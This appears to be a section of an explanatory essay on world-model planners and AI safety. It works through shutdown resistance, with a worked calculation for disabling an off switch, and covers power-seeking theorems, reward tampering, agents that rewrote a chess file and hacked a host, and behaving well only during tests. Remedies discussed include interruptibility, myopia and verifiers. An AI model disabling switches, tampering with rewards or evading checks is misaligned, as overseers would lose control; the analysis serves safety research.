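| Self-awareness | It understands that it is part of the world and affects it | No |
| Planning | It considers many courses of action, including long ones | Yes, within the game |
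| Consequentialism | It judges plans by the value of their outcomes | Yes |
| Scale | Distant and long-term effects influence its choices | No |
| Coherence | Its parts work together towards the plan it judges best | Yes |
| Flexibility | It changes its plans when circumstances change | Yes, after any legal reply |

Both missing components depend on what the model covers. A thousand times as many search passes would make the engine better at planning, but its model would still not include the computer it runs on, its owner or anything after the game ends. This explains why chess engines could improve for decades without becoming more dangerous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests similar restrictions for AI in general: developers could reduce risk by keeping a system's knowledge narrow or limiting the scope of its actions.

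Drexler puts more weight on the goal, arguing that almost all practical tasks are limited in scope and time, and that a system working on such a task gains nothing from long-term projects such as acquiring resources. Developers can strengthen this effect by penalizing the system for the computing power it uses, so that training removes abilities the task doesn't need. On this view, even an extremely capable system could safely design machines. One component would turn the customer's wishes into specifications, others would propose and test designs, and people would decide what to build.

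Limits on time and computing power protect well against harmful plans that take longer or use more computing power than the intended route, but only weakly against shortcuts. A program with three minutes on its clock can't benefit from building a computer factory. But rewriting a file takes less effort than beating a chess engine, so neither a deadline nor a penalty for using computing power would have discouraged the agents that rewrote the file instead. A planner that models the real world might also have reasons to resist its operators, but that depends on more than the length of the task.

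### What the exact simulator ruled out

The exact simulator determined what a classical engine could plan about, so it was more than a convenience, even though MuZero plays as well without one. A chess simulator stores the pieces, whose turn it is, the castling rights and a few similar facts. It has no variable for the opponent's mood or the power supply, so no search can use them, however long it runs. Anyone can read the program to see what the engine can plan about.

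Bostrom describes a search that had no such boundary. Researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many random variations and keeps the best, to design an electronic oscillator, and they tested each design on real hardware. The winning circuit looked as if it shouldn't work, but it was a crude radio receiver that used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and picked up signals from nearby computers. The algorithm could not have found this solution in a circuit simulator, because the simulation wouldn't have included those computers.

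The oscillator was harmless, and the algorithm had no model of anything, including the laboratory. It needed only a test whose results the outside world could affect. Keeping the outside world out of a planner's model is therefore not enough if the planner trains in an open setting, because trial and error can find a shortcut that nobody put in the model.

A learned model has no fixed boundary of this kind, since it can cover whatever the system observes. Suppose a chess robot watches the table through a camera and learns to predict whether it will win. If it is trained like MuZero, its model keeps any information that improves its predictions of reward, value and policy. The opponent's face is useful if tired opponents lose more often, and the position of the robot's elbow is useful if knocking over the clock sometimes leads to a forfeit. A programmer extending a chess simulator would have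 to write rules for people and clocks, but nobody would have to add them to the learned model.

MuZero replaced the simulator with a learned model, but its chess model still contains only chess because its inputs are board positions. Drexler notes that information missing from a system's inputs in both training and use will also be missing from its outputs. Inference can extend the information a system has, but only to a limited degree. In his example, no system could work out a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics that included no language. The impossible positions that Guei and colleagues found in MuZero's search trees were mistakes about the board, not about the world around it.

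With a learned model, the limits on what the engine can represent depend on the training data instead of the program, which makes them harder to check. Anyone reading a chess simulator's code can see that it doesn't include the opponent's face. The developer of a learned model has to know what the recordings contain and what a network could infer from them. Even a record of online games may include the time taken for each move, which gives some information about when a player is tired or distracted.

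Broad training data also make it easier for a model to acquire strategic awareness. Nobody has written an exact simulator of a company or a government, so a planner that needed one would have remained confined to games. A model trained on ordinary text learns about passwords, managers and off switches from the same documents it learns to write reports from. Its developers may never have wanted it to have this knowledge, but excluding it would take deliberate work.

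## Would a planner that models the real world gain reasons to resist its operators?

A planner whose model includes the machine it runs on can predict what happens when somebody switches that machine off. In a March 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argued that this would make even a chess-playing robot dangerous unless its designers were very careful. The robot would stop people from unplugging it, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources, all to play more chess.

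### The chess robot's argument

The part of the argument that concerns the off switch needs six premises:

1. The robot has a goal in the world, such as winning as many games as possible.
2. It chooses actions by predicting their effect on that goal.
3. Its model predicts that a robot that is off wins no games.
4. It has some action that makes a shutdown less likely.
5. That action costs fewer games than the shutdown would.
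6. Nothing else in its goal, such as a penalty for disobedience, outweighs the difference.

It follows that the robot takes the action, though none of the premises involves fear or an instinct for survival. AlphaZero meets the first two premises within a game, but not the third or fourth, because its model contains no switch and its only outputs are moves. The fourth is much easier to meet for a program with internet access. *The shutdown problem*, a philosophy paper, mentions that an agent could resist shutdown by disabling the switch, making promises or threats, copying itself to new servers, or blocking people's access to the power source.

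Omohundro expected almost every sufficiently powerful system to end up in this position, whatever its design. He argued that a system that can improve itself will remove inconsistent preferences because they waste resources, and will come to act as if it were maximising a single utility function. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste its fuel. This argument supports the second premise but not the sixth, because a utility function can rank any outcome highest, including the one in which the robot lets its operator turn it off.

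### An off switch in ten steps

Suppose a system has ten steps of work ahead, each worth 1. After the first step, its operator will switch it off with probability 0.4. The system can disable the switch, but this uses up the first step. The expected totals are

$$\text{leave it alone: } 1 + 0.6 \times 9 = 6.4 \qquad\qquad \text{disable it: } 0 + 9 = 9$$

A planner that maximises the total disables the switch when p(N − 1) is greater than 1, where N is the number of steps and p is the probability of shutdown. The shutdown probability must exceed about 11% for ten steps but only 1% for 101 steps, so longer tasks give a planner a reason to resist even an operator who rarely intervenes.

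The operator may also have a reason for stopping the system. If the system could avoid a shutdown altogether by giving up 0.05 per step to work in a way the operator approves of, it would earn 9.5, which is more than it would earn by disabling the switch. The threat of a shutdown can therefore encourage good behaviour, or behaviour that looks good to whoever is watching.

The result also depends on what the model has learned. If the training data contains no examples of the switch being used, the model predicts 10 for leaving it alone and 9 for disabling it, so the planner leaves it alone. This planner is safe because its model is wrong, and better data would correct the model. Each time the operator uses the switch, the system records an example of the switch's effect.

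Making the model stochastic has a similar effect. A model that predicts only the most likely next state leaves out the shutdown, because the system usually stays on. A chance node includes both outcomes and gives the correct 6.4. But a deterministic model doesn't reliably keep the risk of shutdown out of the planner's estimates, since MuZero's value network learns averages and could estimate the remaining nine steps at 5.4 without representing the shutdown as a separate event. The improvements that stop a planner from overrating gambles also help it account for the chance that an operator will interrupt it.

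The experiments that introduced MuZero, TD-MPC2, Dreamer 4 and V-JEPA 2 measured task performance and never gave the planner an off switch it could disable, so they provide no evidence on whether such planners would behave as the calculation predicts. A direct test could train two models for a simulated task with an off switch, one on records that include shutdowns and one on records that don't. The chess agents that Bondarenko and colleagues tested did act outside their task by rewriting the position file, but they had no operator to resist.

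### Do most goals favour staying on?

The ten-step example involves a single goal and convenient numbers. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what happens across all possible goals. They define the power of a state s as

$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

The reward function R assigns a reward to every state, and V* is the most total reward an agent starting from s can get under R. The formula averages over many reward functions and leaves out the reward for s itself, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front keeps the result finite when the discount γ is close to 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a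 power of 2/3, because the better of two random numbers averages 2/3.

The main result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited time. Suppose such an agent can settle permanently in one of three states, "off", "room A" or "room B", with rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. "Off" gets the highest reward in two of the six possible arrangements. With 100 states to settle in, "off" is best in 1 in 100 arrangements. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour avoiding a given resting state as favour ending up in it, provided another resting state is available. In *Pac-Man*, most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghosts, although most are unrelated to the game's usual score.

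The theorem applies to optimal agents in fully observable environments with a finite number of states, and it requires shutdown to be a state the agent cannot leave. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they say that nobody yet understands formally when seeking power in their sense takes power away from others.

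*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxes the condition that the agent must be optimal. It covers any system whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes and whose goal can be changed to favour different outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis that includes the same work, predicts that learned policies will tend to seek power for most settings of the reward function, insofar as they optimise the reward they trained on. Many trained systems may not optimise that reward.

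In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that these theorems don't support the fears people base on them. One objection is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. Thorstad would find more money useful for many purposes, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that an AI system would seek power almost no matter how much it harmed others.

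Another objection replaces the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either operators can solve the problem by offering agents a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, in which case we can learn little about shutdown by counting states either.

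Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about trained systems by rearranging rewards. Many possible sets of values favour robbing an old lady, but a person who helps her across the street didn't avoid them by luck, because the values people are brought up with aren't random. Turner and colleagues partly concede this point, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

The last two objections seriously weaken the theorem as a forecast, but they don't affect the ten-step example, which doesn't count goals. It needs only one task, a known chance of interruption and a way to prevent it. Thorstad's bank example depends on a person having other values that restrain them, and a tree search that maximises one score has no such values unless its designers add them. He suggests that language models already have such values, and reports that GPT-4o refused, with good moral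 reasons, when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what a system would do during a long task. Still, Thorstad is right that the difference between 6.4 and 9 gives a planner a reason to disable a switch, but no reason to take over the world.

### Changing the score instead of earning it

A planner that models its surroundings may also find that it can change how its success is measured, as Omohundro discussed in his lecture. If the chess robot's goal is to maximize an internal count of its wins, the best plan is to increase the count without playing.

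Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, propose a way to remove this incentive. Their post accompanies *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). *Reward tampering* means changing the process that produces the reward, whereas an agent that merely games its reward exploits a badly chosen score and leaves the scoring process alone. The remedy depends on which reward function the planner uses to evaluate an imagined future. Write $R_t$ for the function installed now and $R_{t+k}$ for the one that will be installed k steps later:

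$$\text{standard: } \sum_k R_{t+k}(s_{t+k}) \qquad\qquad \text{current function: } \sum_k R_t(s_{t+k})$$

Suppose the chess robot can win one game per step for ten steps, or spend the first step rewriting its reward function to return 100 per step whatever happens. The standard sum of rewards is 900 for the rewrite and 10 for playing chess. If the robot instead scores both plans with its current reward function, the rewrite gets 0 because the robot wins no games, so it plays chess.

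This design can create the opposite problem. If the operators plan to switch the robot from chess to draughts after the first step, the planner predicts one chess win if the robot allows the switch and nine if it spends that step preventing it. Since the current function rewards chess wins, the robot now has a reason to protect its goal from correction. Everitt and colleagues also consider a planner that ignores such changes and predicts its own future actions as if the current function would stay in place. This planner predicts ten wins if it does nothing, so it has no reason to interfere, but it relies on a prediction its designers know to be false.

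MuZero learns to predict whatever reward it receives, so if its records included a successful rewrite, it would learn to expect the 100s. The robot planner in *V-JEPA 2* instead compares predicted states with a picture of the finished task, so it would gain nothing by changing a later score. But a robot could hold a photograph of the finished task in front of its camera. Thorstad describes a simple simulated agent that similarly learned to put a bucket over its head, because its reward depended on how few unwatered tomatoes it could see.

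Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that an advanced agent may reach such a plan by reasoning about its evidence. In their example, a box displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent can't tell from past experience whether the reward depends on what the box displays or on what the camera sees. It could test this by putting a sheet of paper with a high number on it in front of the camera. If the reward goes up, the agent learns that it can raise its reward by controlling what the camera sees.

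The argument assumes that the agent forms hypotheses at least as well as a person does, plans sensibly when it is uncertain, and can run the test without giving up much. It also assumes that the agent doesn't start with a strong bias towards the explanation its designers intended, and that it has enough possible actions to gain control of its reward and defend it. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, under assumptions like these the agent would outcompete people for energy, leaving none for growing food, because a little more energy could always make its hold on its reward slightly more secure.

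The argument needs an agent that cares about reward far into the future, since one that plans for an hour gains little from building defences around its camera. In *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), Cohen and different co-authors therefore focus on long-term planning agents. They propose that governments stop developers from building sufficiently capable ones, because an agent that recognises a safety test can behave well until it is over. The assumption about bias seems the easiest to doubt, since a model trained on human writing has learned from a great deal of text about what people intend when they give rewards. But nobody has shown that this knowledge reliably determines what the model pursues.

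### LeCun's planner with fixed objectives

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants to build planners with learned models of the real world and thinks they will be safer than language models. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes a system that predicts the results of possible actions and chooses those with the lowest cost. Part of the cost comes from a module called the *intrinsic cost*, which resembles animal drives such as hunger and pain. Another part comes from the critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost. LeCun says neither learning nor outside intervention should be able to change the intrinsic cost module, so that the system does not drift towards bad behaviour.

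A fixed cost helps with reward tampering in much the same way as Everitt and colleagues' current reward function. It doesn't remove the off-switch problem, as Byrnes argues in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. LeCun's suggested drives include hunger, pain and curiosity. If hunger means a low battery and the system predicts that people may refuse to recharge it, it has a reason to find a power supply they don't control. Byrnes says removing these drives wouldn't be enough, because a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell creates similar incentives. He adds that the system may need curiosity to learn.

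LeCun also suggests social drives, such as finding it pleasant to see people happy. Byrnes imagines building such a drive by having people rate video clips for joy, praise and pain, and training a network to predict the ratings. A planner could then get an excellent score by strapping people into beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. It might also find odd video textures that make the network predict great joy. These cases are unlike any of the rated clips, so the danger is the same as in model exploitation, except that the error is in the goal instead of the world model's predictions.

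*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* responds to Byrnes by proposing changes to the architecture. LeCun has put more weight on *guardrails*, fixed costs that penalise dangerous behaviour. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that in 2025 he named as examples subservience to humans, empathy, and simple rules such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. In his lecture slides from April 2026, also titled *World Models*, he adds guardrail costs to every predicted step of a plan. He also recommends planning over reinforcement learning, which he would use only to adjust the model or the critic when a plan doesn't turn out as predicted.

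In the ten-step example, a guardrail that subtracts more than 2.6 points for disabling the switch makes leaving it alone the better choice. This is an advantage over a planner with only a task score. But the guardrail has to cover every way of preventing a shutdown, including a well-timed promise or a copy on another server, and the planner will favour any method the guardrail misses. A rule about knives is fairly easy to turn into a measurement, but LeCun's slides give no formula for subservience or empathy. They show only where the guardrails enter the calculation, so Byrnes's main question remains unanswered.

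LeCun has become more dismissive of the danger. He now chairs AMI Labs, which he founded to build systems of this kind. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about recent incidents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He replied that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the barriers meant to confine them. In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 박 (2026) reports that LeCun, speaking in Seoul that October, called an AI takeover science fiction and said that AI improves too gradually for a system that could dominate humanity to appear suddenly.

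Better sandboxes would help, because they remove the actions the fourth premise requires. But LeCun's description of the agents doesn't count against Omohundro, whose chess robot also does exactly what its goal specifies. Gradual progress gives people time to notice and correct failures, provided the systems can't hide failures before people have learned to detect them.

### What it costs to remove the reason to resist

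One family of remedies makes a planner indifferent to interruption. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn more reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in. If the robot counts the lost time against working outside, it learns to stay indoors. The paper's solution is for the robot to learn as if the interruption hadn't happened. Some forms of Q-learning already do this, because they value an action by the best action that could follow it, whatever an operator forces the robot to do next. In the ten-step example, such a learner values leaving the switch alone at 10 and has no reason to touch it.

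*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) argues that this approach needs only a simple change to the reward and should keep working even if the agent becomes far more capable than the people controlling it. It is more robust than relying on a model that has no data about the switch, because the planner can model the switch fully and still have no reason to disable it.

The drawback is that the planner also has no reason to prepare for a shutdown or to keep the switch working. It might start melting a batch of metal at 4:55 even though the operators switch everything off at five, and it may cut the cable to the switch if the cable is in its way. A version that compensates the planner for the reward it loses needs an accurate estimate of that loss. In the ten-step example, the correct amount is 9. If the estimate is 12, a shutdown after the first step is worth 13 in total,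 compared with 10 for finishing the work, so the planner gains by provoking a shutdown.

A short horizon is a simpler remedy. A planner that looks only two steps ahead never gains by using one of them to disable the switch. Cohen and colleagues discuss this *myopia* as a remedy, along with imitating people and avoiding risk, and have concerns about all three. One obvious drawback is that a myopic planner won't act for a benefit that takes a month to arrive. A short search is also easy to mistake for a short horizon. TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead, but its value network estimates all the reward that follows, including any that a shutdown would take away. To make it myopic, its designers would have to shorten the value network's horizon.

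Another option is to use the world model only for prediction and leave the decisions to people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own, develops theories to explain its data, and answers questions with probabilities. It could also block another AI system's proposed action if it estimates that the chance of harm is too high.

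Leaving every decision to people is slow, and turning a predictor into a planner takes little work, because a short program can propose a hundred actions, use the predictor to estimate the likely result of each, and carry out the best. If the predictor instead serves as a check on a separate agent, that agent may find harmful plans that the check misses. For example, if the check has an independent 1% chance of missing each harmful plan, an agent that submits 100 different ones has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

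*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes combining a world model with a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable and a verifier that checks a proof, rather than an estimate, that the system will stay within them. People can inspect the model and the statement before the system runs, and a planner's arguments can't override a valid proof. However, someone first has to define harm precisely, which is much easier for a power grid than for an assistant that writes messages. The proof also covers only what the model contains, so it would miss an influence outside the model, like the radio signals in Bostrom's oscillator example.
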